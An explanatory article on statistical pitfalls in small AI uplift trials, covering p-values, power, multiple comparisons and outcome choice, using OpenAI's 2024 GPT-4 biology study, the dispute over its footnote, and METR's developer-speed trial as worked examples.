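# Statistical pitfalls in small AI uplift studies: outcome choice, multiple comparisons, subgroups and reporting

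## What an uplift study measures and how its result is tested

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants the AI system, withhold it from the others, set everyone the same tasks and compare the scores. This design, the randomised controlled trial, comes from medicine. Researchers have used it to study AI in programming, law and customer service. The work is especially urgent in biology, where companies and governments want to know whether a chatbot would help someone with little training do something dangerous. The results can affect whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards, so it is important to know whether a reported gain is real or due to chance differences between the groups.

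Uplift means the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with the same work done without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, lists several conflicting definitions. Some organisations count any gain in performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied the term to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the label a misnomer because it suggests improvement, when the change may be zero or negative.

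### Random assignment and the internet-only control

Random assignment lets chance decide who goes into which group, or arm, of a study. Skill and motivation then differ between the arms only by luck, and statistical tests can estimate how large a gap luck alone would tend to produce. Comparing people who already use AI with people who do not would cost less than running an experiment, but the two groups would differ in much more than their tools. The AI users might be younger, keener or better trained, and any of these could explain a higher score.

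For example, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for a laboratory trial. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to a control arm with the internet and 77 to an AI arm with the internet plus large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from three companies. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm a sample came from, but the participants necessarily knew whether they had LLMs. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said this limits such studies, because part of any measured effect may come from what people expect of AI.

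The control arm gets internet access because the question is what AI adds to the resources people already have. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of GPT-4, made this a design principle, on the grounds that a model does not increase access to any worrying information it supplies if a search engine supplies it too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines uplift as the gain over public tools alone.

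An uplift figure therefore depends on the comparison arm as well as the model. The same chatbot will show less uplift against a good search engine than against a poor one. An internet-only arm is also getting harder to maintain because search engines now include AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and the chatbots, but 4 of the 76 people in their control arm still reported occasionally using AI tools. If the AI does help, its use in the control arm makes the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift.

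Researchers decide who gets access to the model, but participants decide whether and how to use it. In OpenAI's study, some people in the AI arm never opened the model, and their scores still counted towards the arm's average. Dropping them would have undone the random assignment, because people who ignore a chatbot may differ from those who rely on it.

### How many people take part

The Paskov interviews are the best source on how large uplift studies usually are. In July and August 2025 the researchers spoke to 16 practitioners about 16 uplift studies, 15 of them randomised. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Because the researchers found interviewees through referrals, these figures describe one network and may not hold for the whole field. But they do include three studies that the interviewees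 expected to stay unpublished for proprietary or security reasons.

Studies of biological risk tend to be smaller still. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier work includes a laboratory study by the AI company Anthropic with 8 participants, and the largest study listed before their own is the 153-person trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) compared five people who had a chatbot and the internet with five who had only the internet. They said the pilot was too small to yield a statistically significant result.

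A study's total number of participants can also make it look larger than it is, because the result comes from comparing its arms. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, then split each set into two arms of 25. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants, an unusually large number, but they were spread over four subject areas with three groups in each, or about 44 people per group. Samples are small partly because of money. Another reason in this field, which OpenAI gave for its own sample size, is that every run of the study exposes a new set of people to hazardous information.

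### The running example

Among the experts in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, each arm had 25 people, and the AI arm averaged 0.88 points more than the control arm on accuracy, scored out of 10. The example here uses those figures and assumes a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which the calculation needs.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People per arm | 25 | OpenAI's expert group |
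| Gap between the averages | 0.88 points | OpenAI's expert group |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 points | Assumed |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.48 points | 1.7 × √(2/25) |
| t | 1.83 | 0.88 ÷ 0.48 |
| One-sided p-value | 0.037 | t distribution, 48 degrees of freedom |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.073 | Twice the one-sided value |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.09 to 1.85 points | 0.88 ± 2.01 × 0.48 |
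| Standardised effect size | 0.52 | 0.88 ÷ 1.7 |

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a standard deviation of 1.7 means that about two thirds of the people in an arm score within 1.7 points of that arm's average. Participants' scores vary a lot in these studies, which makes any effect of the AI harder to detect.

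Averages scatter less than individual scores because high and low scores partly cancel out. The standard error is the expected scatter of an estimate, here the gap between the two arms' averages, if the whole study were repeated many times with new participants. Squaring the standard deviation gives 2.89, and dividing that by the 25 people in an arm gives 0.116, the variance of one arm's average. Both averages are uncertain, so the variance of the gap is twice that, 0.231. The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.48 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people.

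Dividing the gap by its standard error gives t, the number of standard errors between the result and zero, which is 1.83 here. To judge whether that is large, suppose the AI made no difference and the study were repeated many times with new participants. Chance alone would put the AI arm ahead by at least 1.83 standard errors in about 3.7% of the runs, so the one-sided p-value is 0.037. The control arm would lead by at least as much in another 3.7%, and counting both gives the two-sided p-value of 0.073.

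Researchers usually fix a significance threshold in advance, most often 0.05, and call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below it. By that rule, the 0.88-point gap in the running example is significant with a one-sided test but not with a two-sided test. With 25 people per arm and this much scatter, the gap has to reach 0.81 points to be significant with a one-sided test and 0.97 points with a two-sided test.

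The two tests disagree in the same way for any standard deviation between about 1.55 and 1.86, not only for the assumed 1.7. Below that range both give a significant result, and above it neither does. OpenAI used one-sided tests and stated in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without a correction for multiple comparisons. This is indirect evidence about the real value. If the footnote refers to the experts and to the 0.05 threshold, the experts' standard deviation must have been under about 1.86, which is consistent with 1.7 but also with 1.2.

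### One side or two

A one-sided test suits a question about whether an effect goes in one particular direction. Hong and colleagues chose a one-sided test because they were asking whether AI improves novices' performance, and they recorded the choice in a pre-registration, a dated public record of the planned analysis made before the data are seen. A one-sided test also suits evaluations meant to warn of dangerous capabilities, because it misses fewer real increases in risk. As OpenAI argued, missing a real increase may be worse than raising a false alarm.

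A one-sided test for improvement cannot show that AI lowered scores. If the AI arm in the running example had scored 0.88 points lower than the control arm, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.963, and the analyst could have reported only that there was no evidence of improvement. That may be acceptable when the sole concern is whether AI makes people more dangerous. It is much harder to defend in a study of programmers' productivity, for example, where a slowdown would be an important finding.

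A one-sided test is most misleading when its direction is chosen after the results are known. An analyst who sees which arm is ahead and then tests only in that direction will get a false positive in 10% of studies where the AI has no effect, while reporting a threshold of 5%. The date on the pre-registration matters because it shows whether the test was chosen in advance. A one-sided p-value of 0.037 is modest evidence for uplift if the researchers named the test beforehand, but if they picked it afterwards, the p-value should be doubled to 0.074, which is above the 5% threshold.

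*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. In the running example, a two-sided test at that level would require a gap of about 1.4 points. Whether the stricter threshold is wise depends on how it affects a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect.

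### Effect size, interval and power

A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the study. The median study in the practitioner interviews would have 55 people per arm if it had two equal arms. With that many people, the same gap of 0.88 and the same scatter would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.008 instead of 0.073, although the AI would have helped people by the same amount. Analysts therefore also report an effect size, which is the size of the difference in either the original units (0.88 points) or standard deviations (0.88 ÷ 1.7 = 0.52, a measure known as Cohen's d). Cohen's d allows comparison between studies with different scoring scales, but an error in the standard deviation also makes d wrong, and the standard deviation in this example is a guess.

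The confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated studies, and in practice one can read it as the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Here it runs from −0.09 to 1.85 points. An interval of this kind includes zero exactly when the two-sided p-value is above 0.05, as it is here. Unlike the test result, the interval also shows that the scores are compatible with anything from a tiny loss of performance to a gain of almost two points on a ten-point scale. Many people would find a gain that large alarming in a study of biological risk.

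Power is the probability that a study gives a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If the AI really adds 0.88 points, a study with 25 people per arm would reach significance about 56% of the time with a one-sided test at 0.05, and about 43% of the time with a two-sided test. At the stricter threshold of 0.005, power falls to roughly 15%. This is a serious objection to using the stricter threshold in small safety studies, because a company could run one, get the likely non-significant result, and present it as reassurance. The stricter threshold makes more sense for studies large enough to detect a real effect with it. Hong and colleagues planned their study for 90% power, which they calculated would take about 75 people per arm.

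### What a p-value does not measure

A p-value of 0.037 means that if the AI had no effect, results at least as extreme as those observed would occur 3.7% of the time. People often misread it as a 3.7% chance that the AI has no effect, and hence a 96.3% chance that it works. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming no effect, it cannot be the probability that this assumption is true. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how plausible an effect was before the study began.

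The share of significant results that are false alarms can be much higher than the test's 5% threshold. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 studies like the running example, each uses a one-sided test at 0.05. The AI truly adds 0.88 points in 500 of them and does nothing in the other 500. About 280 of the studies of useful AI systems (56%) and 25 of the studies of useless ones (5%) give significant results, so about 8% of the significant results are false alarms. If only 100 of the 1,000 AI systems were useful, their studies would give about 56 significant results and the 900 studies of useless systems would give 45. The share of false alarms would then rise to about 44% at the same threshold.

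## The 2024 GPT-4 biology study and the dispute over its result

The 0.88-point gap in the running example comes from the GPT-4 study that OpenAI published on 31 January 2024. The company was trying to build a "tripwire", a test to warn it when a model starts to give people better access to dangerous biological information than the internet does. It concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". Critics argued that OpenAI's own figures showed more than a mild uplift, and based much of their argument on a footnote.

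### How OpenAI ran the study

The 50 experts were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and the 50 students had each taken at least one university course in biology. In each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to the internet alone and 25 to the internet plus GPT-4. In the AI arm, experts used a research-only version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get past its safeguards.

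The study divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote one research task for each. Every participant attempted all five tasks, in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The median participant took about three hours, and 2 of the 100 ran out of time. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan.

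OpenAI recorded five outcomes for each task. Three were scores from 1 to 10, for accuracy (including all the key steps), completeness (including the practical details needed to carry them out) and innovation (taking new approaches). The other two were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the task's difficulty. An outside expert with a doctorate in virology scored the answers against a rubric, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader checked them again. The human graders did not know which answers came from people with GPT-4.

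Under the accuracy rubric, anyone who missed an early step got no points for later steps in the same part of the answer. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a participant who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as one who got nothing right. Such a rule can spread the scores out, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

### What OpenAI found

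| Outcome | Experts: AI arm minus control | Students: AI arm minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | No trend, low scores throughout | No trend, low scores throughout |
| Time taken | No evidence of a saving | No evidence of a saving |
| Self-rated difficulty (1–10) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

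The AI arm had higher average accuracy on almost every task in both cohorts. OpenAI compared the arms with one-sided t-tests for each outcome, task and cohort, then applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. No difference was statistically significant after the correction. OpenAI also found no significant differences with the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the scores and does not require them to be normally distributed. More people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

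The completeness figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI could not tell whether the participants with GPT-4 had found more information or had only recorded more of it. Language models write long, detailed answers, while people using a search engine do not always write down everything they find. Graders may also have been able to guess from long answers which arm a participant was in, which would weaken the blinding.

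OpenAI also states its conclusion differently in different parts of the report. At the top, the company describes the uplift as at most mild and too small to be conclusive. In the discussion, it raises the possibility of a real effect, interpreting the same results as indicating that research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". The company also wrote that it did not know what size of increase would be dangerous, so it had no standard by which to call 0.88 points mild.

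### Footnote C

OpenAI stated that the accuracy differences were not significant, but acknowledged in footnote C that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The result's significance therefore depends on whether total accuracy was the study's only test or one of many.

OpenAI gives no exact p-values for the differences in average scores, so it is hard to judge how much the company concedes in the footnote. A p-value of 0.049 and one of 0.002 would both fit the footnote, but the second would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI's appendix has a heading for data downloads. Participant-level scores would be enough to calculate the missing p-values and replace the assumed standard deviation of 1.7 with the real one.

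OpenAI also does not state what number it divided the threshold by. Five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. If the company corrected only for the five tasks within one outcome and one cohort, the threshold was 0.01. The running example's one-sided p-value of 0.037 is above both, and above the 0.025 threshold for a correction for just two tests. If 1.7 is about right, the exact divisor hardly matters, because the result is significant only without a correction.

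The footnote is also unclear about who it covers. OpenAI wrote "this difference", in the singular, after giving one difference for students and another for experts. The technology writer Ben Werdmuller quotes a news report from The Verge that took the footnote to mean all participants. Some arithmetic narrows the options:

- For the students alone, a gap of 0.25 points would pass a one-sided test at 0.05 only if their standard deviation were below about 0.53 points. That is very little scatter on a scale from 1 to 10.
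- For the experts alone, the limit is the 1.86 points worked out earlier, which is easy to believe.
- For all 100 people together, the average gap is about 0.57 points with 50 people per arm, and the limit is about 1.7 points, which is also believable.

The footnote therefore probably refers either to the experts or to all participants. If it refers to all participants, the experts would account for most of the effect. The footnote does not cover the other outcomes or the individual tasks. Walsh claimed more than the footnote supports by writing that, without the correction, "the results would have been statistically significant".

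### Marcus's objections

Soon after the study appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, published a detailed critique in his newsletter. Press coverage had treated the study as reassuring, but Marcus thought the results should worry people.

Marcus objected mainly to the correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers use it to guard against running many tests with no clear prediction and reporting whichever one comes out significant. Marcus argued that OpenAI had one obvious prediction, that GPT-4 would make people more accurate, and should have tested it with a single t-test on total accuracy. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking because a needless correction had hidden an effect instead of creating a false one, though he thought the mistake was probably innocent. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as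 its primary outcome before collecting the data, but it does not report having done so.

Marcus also quoted an academic friend who expected a more sophisticated method, analysis of covariance, to show a "massively significant" effect, but who had not done the calculation. This method compares groups after adjusting for other differences between the participants. If "massively significant" means a one-sided p-value below 0.001, a plain t-test on the experts would reach that level only if their standard deviation were under about 0.95 points. An analysis of covariance could reach it with a larger standard deviation, but only if the adjustment explained much of the variation in scores, and the published averages don't show that it would.

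Marcus also argued that a study cannot prove a null hypothesis, here that GPT-4 makes no difference. This is correct, and it counts against anyone who read the study as showing that GPT-4 was safe. It counts less against OpenAI, which had described the uplift as mild and inconclusive, not zero. The weak point in OpenAI's wording is "at most", because putting an upper limit on an effect requires a confidence interval, and the text of the study gives none for the accuracy gap. In the running example, the interval reaches 1.85 points, more than twice the observed gap.

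Marcus was also right that 25 people per condition is a very small sample. He added that with a larger one he doubted "there would be any question about significance at all". Walsh said, more carefully, that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. Both claims hold only if the gap stayed about the same. A larger study would estimate the true effect more precisely, and its estimate might differ from the first one. In the running example, the data are about as compatible with a true gap of 0.3 points as with one of 1.5.

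### Five tasks out of five

Marcus also made an argument that needs neither a correction nor a standard deviation. On all five tasks, more experts in the AI arm than in the control arm scored at least 8 out of 10. He reasoned that if GPT-4 made no difference, each task would be like a coin toss, and the probability of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32, or 0.031. He therefore called the result significant "even by that crude measure".

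The calculation requires the results on the five tasks to be independent, and they are not, because the same 50 experts did all five. Random assignment will sometimes put more capable or more diligent people in the AI arm, and that arm will then tend to lead on every task even if GPT-4 doesn't help. In that case, the five leads mostly reflect a single chance difference between the groups.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between the gaps on different tasks. If the correlation is 0, the gap on one task doesn't help predict the gap on another, and if it is 1, the gaps rise and fall together exactly. In a trial like this one, this correlation matches the correlation between people's scores on different tasks within the same arm.

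If the gaps on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the AI arm has a 1 in 6 chance of leading on all five tasks by luck alone. The gap on each task can be treated as luck specific to that task minus luck shared by all five, such as how able the control arm happened to be. If these six pieces of luck are independent and vary equally, half of each gap's variance comes from the shared piece, which gives the correlation of 0.5. The AI arm leads on all five tasks exactly when the shared piece is the smallest of the six, and each piece is equally likely to be the smallest.

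| Correlation between task gaps | Chance that the AI arm leads on all five tasks if GPT-4 has no effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% (1 in 32) |
| 0.1 | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% (1 in 6) |
| 0.8 | 29% |

OpenAI does not report the correlation, so 0.5 is an assumption. The differences in organisms and processes between tasks would lower it, but research skill and effort carry over between tasks, which would raise it. The argument fails even if the correlation is weak, because the chance passes 5% at a correlation of about 0.09.

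Unlike a coin toss, a comparison of small counts of people can end in a tie, which works in Marcus's favour. On the one task for which he spells out the numbers, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark, against 1 of the 25 without it, or 5 of 50 overall. If one expert in ten would reach the mark on any task, with or without GPT-4, the arms would tie about 19% of the time and the AI arm would lead outright about 40% of the time. The chance of five outright leads would then be about 1% if the tasks were independent. If the gaps between the arms were correlated across tasks, that chance would pass 5% at a correlation a little above 0.25 and reach roughly 10% at 0.5. On these assumptions, the five leads are better evidence than the table suggests, but they are convincing only if the tasks are nearly independent.

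The same problem affects the count that Marcus's friend relied on, in which the AI arm led in 9 of the 10 comparisons (five tasks in each of two cohorts). If AI had no effect and all ten comparisons were independent, the AI arm would lead in at least nine about 1.1% of the time. It is reasonable to treat the two cohorts as independent, because the experts and the students were different people. But if the comparisons within each cohort have a correlation of 0.5, every number of leads from zero to five is equally likely in that cohort, and the chance of nine or more leads out of ten rises to 1 in 12. The counts also add little to the evidence from the average gaps, because both come from the same participants' answers.

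### OpenAI's reservations and later work

OpenAI also had doubts about significance testing, because standard methods aim to limit false positives, whereas false negatives, real risks that the test misses, make the tripwire unreliable. It acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects, and it planned to use the data to choose sample sizes for later evaluations. Marcus made a similar point about missed risks when he wrote that even a tiny effect could be disastrous in this field. Both sides also agree that the difference in total accuracy was significant when tested alone and without correction, but they disagree about whether that was the right test.

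To limit false negatives, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern and recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it. If that effect were 0.88 points and the standard deviation 1.7, a one-sided test would need a little over 80 people per arm, more than three times as many as OpenAI had.

Later authors have not always described OpenAI's work accurately. The 2024 review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* correctly reports that the study found no statistically significant uplift. But Gupta and colleagues describe OpenAI's internal evaluations as relying on qualitative judgments, without control groups or randomisation, although the GPT-4 study had both. Walsh wrote that the study used just one threat scenario, which does not fit OpenAI's account of five tasks on different organisms and processes. None of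 these authors reanalyses the participants' scores.

Marcus had asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single pre-registered test. OpenAI ran another human trial on the same five stages, described in *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, with GPT-4o (a later model), or with a research-only version of GPT-4o that did not refuse. OpenAI showed the pass rates in a chart, but the accompanying text includes no sample sizes, differences between groups or significance tests, so the new trial does little to resolve the dispute over the first.

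By August 2025 OpenAI was also using questions on the five stages to test models without human participants. In the tests reported in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), AI models wrote the answers and another model, o1-preview, graded them. OpenAI had first checked o1-preview's grading against a biosecurity expert's. The models seemed able to bring together relevant information at all five stages. Such a test costs far less than a human trial and exposes no new group of people to hazardous information, but it cannot measure uplift because it has no internet-only arm.

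## Choosing the outcome measure and how to score it

The dispute over GPT-4 arose partly because OpenAI recorded five outcomes and did not report having named one in advance as the main test. An outcome measure is whatever researchers record to judge whether the AI helped, and the right one depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it lets people do something dangerous that they couldn't do before. An employer buying coding tools wants to know whether work gets finished sooner. An average score on a written exercise doesn't directly measure either.

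*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a well-run trial with the wrong measure gives a credible answer to the wrong question. Paskov and colleagues interviewed one practitioner running a cybersecurity study who doubted that its test environment was realistic enough for the measured uplift to matter. Another pointed out that researchers have to pick one route to a harmful result to study, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

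### What the common measures capture

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the key steps are right | A correct plan on paper may still fail in practice |
| Completeness | How much of the necessary detail is present | Long answers score well |
| Time | How long the task takes | Faster work may be worse work |
| Self-report | How much people think the AI helped | People misjudge how they would have done without it |
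| End-to-end success | Whether someone finishes the whole job | Success may be too rare for a small study to detect |
| Partial progress | How many steps someone completes | Gains on early steps may not carry through to the end |

End-to-end success is usually the outcome closest to what decision-makers care about, but studying it requires many participants. Suppose 2% of people can finish a difficult job with the internet alone and 6% can with an AI system. Even with this threefold increase, there is a 21% chance that nobody in a 25-person AI arm finishes. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level would need nearly 300 people per arm to detect the difference with 80% power.

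Scoring partial progress gives researchers more data. Several of the practitioners in the Paskov interviews recommended scoring sub-tasks for this reason, and the 2026 laboratory trial also recorded how far its participants got. But a gain on one step may not carry over to the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern in data on more than 100,000 software developers. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives their figures for AI agents that write code alongside the developer: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and 20% more software releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They also found moderately more new apps in the major app marketplaces, but no increase in total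 usage.

Any of these could be used to measure "productivity", but the reported effect would be about 37 times as large for lines of code as for releases.

### Measures that favour the AI arm for the wrong reason

Some measures rise when people use AI even if it has not made them more capable. Completeness in the GPT-4 study may be one, since language models write long answers. The completeness gap between participants with and without GPT-4 was twice as large for experts as for students, but the experts used a research-only version of the model. In one example that OpenAI describes, that version listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10, so longer lists could explain some of the difference between experts and students.

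*Principles and Guidelines* requires the same scoring rubric in both arms, which is necessary but doesn't solve this problem. A rubric that gives a point for every relevant detail favours long answers, and the AI arm produces more of them. Hiding the arm from the graders doesn't help either, because the extra details are still in the answers. Researchers could instead set the same length limit for everyone, or give both arms a checklist of the kinds of detail to record. They could also ask participants afterwards what they found but left out. A pilot in which graders score short and long versions of the same answer would show how many points length alone adds.

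Counts of code have a similar weakness, because developers with AI may write wordier code that does the same thing, or split one change into several smaller ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, raised this objection to earlier field studies, which had found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code, commits and pull requests. In their own trial, they avoided the problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and measuring how long the task took.

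### Averaging several tasks into one score

A composite outcome combines several measures into a single score. One example is the total accuracy in OpenAI's footnote, which combines each participant's results on five tasks. The combined result can look significant even when none of the five results is convincing alone and the AI helped by the same amount on each task.

In the running example, we assume that the AI adds 0.88 points on each of the five tasks, that scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 2.36, and that scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.4. With 25 people per arm, the standard error of the gap between arms on one task is 2.36 × √(2/25) = 0.67 points. That gives a t of 1.32 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, so none of the five tasks reaches significance.

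Now average each person's five scores. The standard deviation of the averages is

2.36 × √((1 + 4 × 0.4) / 5) = 1.70

which is the figure the running example has used all along. The gap is still 0.88 points but its standard error falls to 0.48, so the p-value falls to 0.037.

Averaging helps because part of each score is specific to the task. Someone may happen to know one topic well, or misread one question, and over five tasks such accidents partly cancel out. Differences in general ability and effort affect all five scores and do not cancel. The benefit therefore depends on the correlation between tasks:

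| Correlation between task scores | Standard deviation of the average | One-sided p-value for a 0.88-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 0.0025 |
| 0.4 | 1.70 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 2.16 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 2.36 | 0.10 |

If the tasks all measure the same thing, using more than one adds no information. Varied tasks give a study more information from the same participants, as long as the AI helps on most of the tasks.

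Averaging scores across tasks makes an effect harder to detect when the AI helps on only one of them. Suppose the AI adds 2 points on one of five tasks and nothing on the other four. Testing that task alone gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. The difference in the five-task average is only 0.4 points, with a p-value of about 0.2, so a study that reported only the average would miss the effect. Missing it matters if that task is the step that normally stops people.

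An average also lets a high score on one task offset failure on another. Someone who scores 10 on four stages and 1 on the fifth averages 8.2, but has failed if the job requires all five. For such a job, the lowest of the five scores or the number of stages passed in sequence would be a better measure. Neither would have measured end-to-end success in OpenAI's study, though, because each task concerned a different organism and process.

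Another choice is how much weight to give each variable. The friend whom Marcus quotes imagined a weighted sum of five variables. There can be good reasons for unequal weights, for example if experts agree that one stage is much harder to get past. But the weights need to be fixed before anyone sees the scores, since an analyst who chooses them afterwards can give the most weight to whichever task showed the largest gap. Equal weights are easier to defend when nobody has a strong reason to use others.

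### Turning a score into a pass or a fail

A threshold outcome replaces a score with a yes or no, such as whether someone reached 8 out of 10. It is easy to explain to a policymaker, but it discards much of the information in the scores. With a cut-off at 8, a 7 counts the same as a 1, so an AI system that raises someone's score from 1 to 7 appears to have no effect on that person.

Counting how many people reach a threshold score, instead of comparing average scores, can more than double the sample a study needs. Suppose the control arm averages 5 points on a task and the AI arm averages 5.88, with scores in both arms normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.36. About 10% of the control arm and 18% of the AI arm would then score at least 8. With a one-sided test at 0.05 and 80% power, comparing the averages takes about 89 people per arm, while comparing the percentages takes about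 218.

| How the analyst scores the task | Control arm | AI arm | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.00 | 5.88 | 89 |
| Share scoring at least 7 | 20% | 32% | 165 |
| Share scoring at least 8 | 10% | 18% | 218 |
| Share scoring at least 9 | 5% | 9% | 335 |

The AI has the same effect in every row. Splitting the scores at 8 reduces precision as much as losing about 60% of the participants, and a higher cut-off reduces it further because fewer people score near it.

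Inconsistent grading also increases the number of participants a study needs. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests that agreement between graders should be above 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At 0.70, roughly 30% of the variation in scores comes from the graders rather than the answers. Removing that variation would cut the 89 people needed per arm to about 62.

There is still a serious argument for using thresholds in safety research. If only a nearly complete procedure is dangerous, raising people's scores from 3 to 5 would give an impressive average gain without adding to the danger. Conversely, if an AI system moves three people in an arm of 25 from 7 to 10 and does nothing for the rest, the average rises by only 0.36 points, even though three more people have succeeded. The calculation above assumes that the AI helps everyone equally. If it mainly helps people who were already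 close to succeeding, the threshold could be the more sensitive measure.

OpenAI used an accuracy score of 8 as its main cut-off. In principle, only a 10 meant that someone had carried out the step successfully, but the company thought that scores close to 10 were also concerning. It compared the arms on each task with Barnard's exact test, a method for small counts. It also counted how many of the five tasks each person scored at least 8 on, and compared those counts between the arms.

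The results were similar at cut-offs of 7 and 8. More experts reached the cut-off with GPT-4, but the difference was not significant on any single task or for the five tasks together. OpenAI called the combined effect sizes "moderately large". An effect can be moderately large and still not significant with 25 people per arm, because an effect just short of half a standard deviation is not significant even in an uncorrected one-sided test. Cut-offs of 9 and 10 were uninformative because very few people scored that high on any task but one.

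Counting how many of the five tasks each person passes recovers some of the lost precision, for the same reason that averaging does. Under the assumptions above, comparing the number of tasks on which people scored 8 or higher would take about 80 people per arm, against 218 for a single task. Comparing their average scores would take about 46. OpenAI's study had 25 per arm, so its threshold analysis had little chance of detecting a difference of this size.

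Marcus objected that the cut-off was arbitrary, that thresholds discard information, and that nobody knows how a score of 8 in the experiment relates to success in the real world, where a group could work together for months and learn from its mistakes. All three points are fair. But he also used the threshold data to suggest that experts were four times as likely to succeed on one task with GPT-4. That ratio comes from 4 experts who succeeded with GPT-4 and 1 who succeeded in the control arm. Fisher's exact test, another method for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.17, and one more success in the control arm would have halved the ratio.

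For a small study, the average score is usually the better primary outcome, with the number of people above a cut-off reported beside it. Researchers who believe that only near-complete success matters should make the number above the cut-off primary, but they then have to recruit enough people to detect a difference in that number.

### Measured time against self-report

Asking people how much AI helped them is easy, but their answers can be badly wrong. The clearest evidence comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In the first half of 2025, Becker and colleagues had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and randomised whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took about two hours on average, and the developers were paid 150 dollars an hour.

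| Source | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Estimate from logged task times | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also reported these times themselves, although the researchers had screen recordings for many of the tasks. Recording how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken under other conditions. Each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so they had to imagine the alternative.

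The developers may also have been judging effort rather than speed. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and it is easy to mistake easier work for faster work. Their estimates were wrong about the direction of the effect on speed, though asking developers would have been a reasonable way to find out whether they liked the tools.

A count of lines of code would also have wrongly suggested that AI sped developers up, because they wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. The researchers could not tell whether AI had led developers to take on more within each task. The method of analysis affected the size of the result but not its direction. A simple comparison of average times gave a 34% slowdown, which fell to 19% after the researchers adjusted for the AI tasks happening to be slightly harder.

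Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study covered only time savings and that there is "no 'one right metric'" for productivity. That is a reason to record several measures, but not to treat them as interchangeable.

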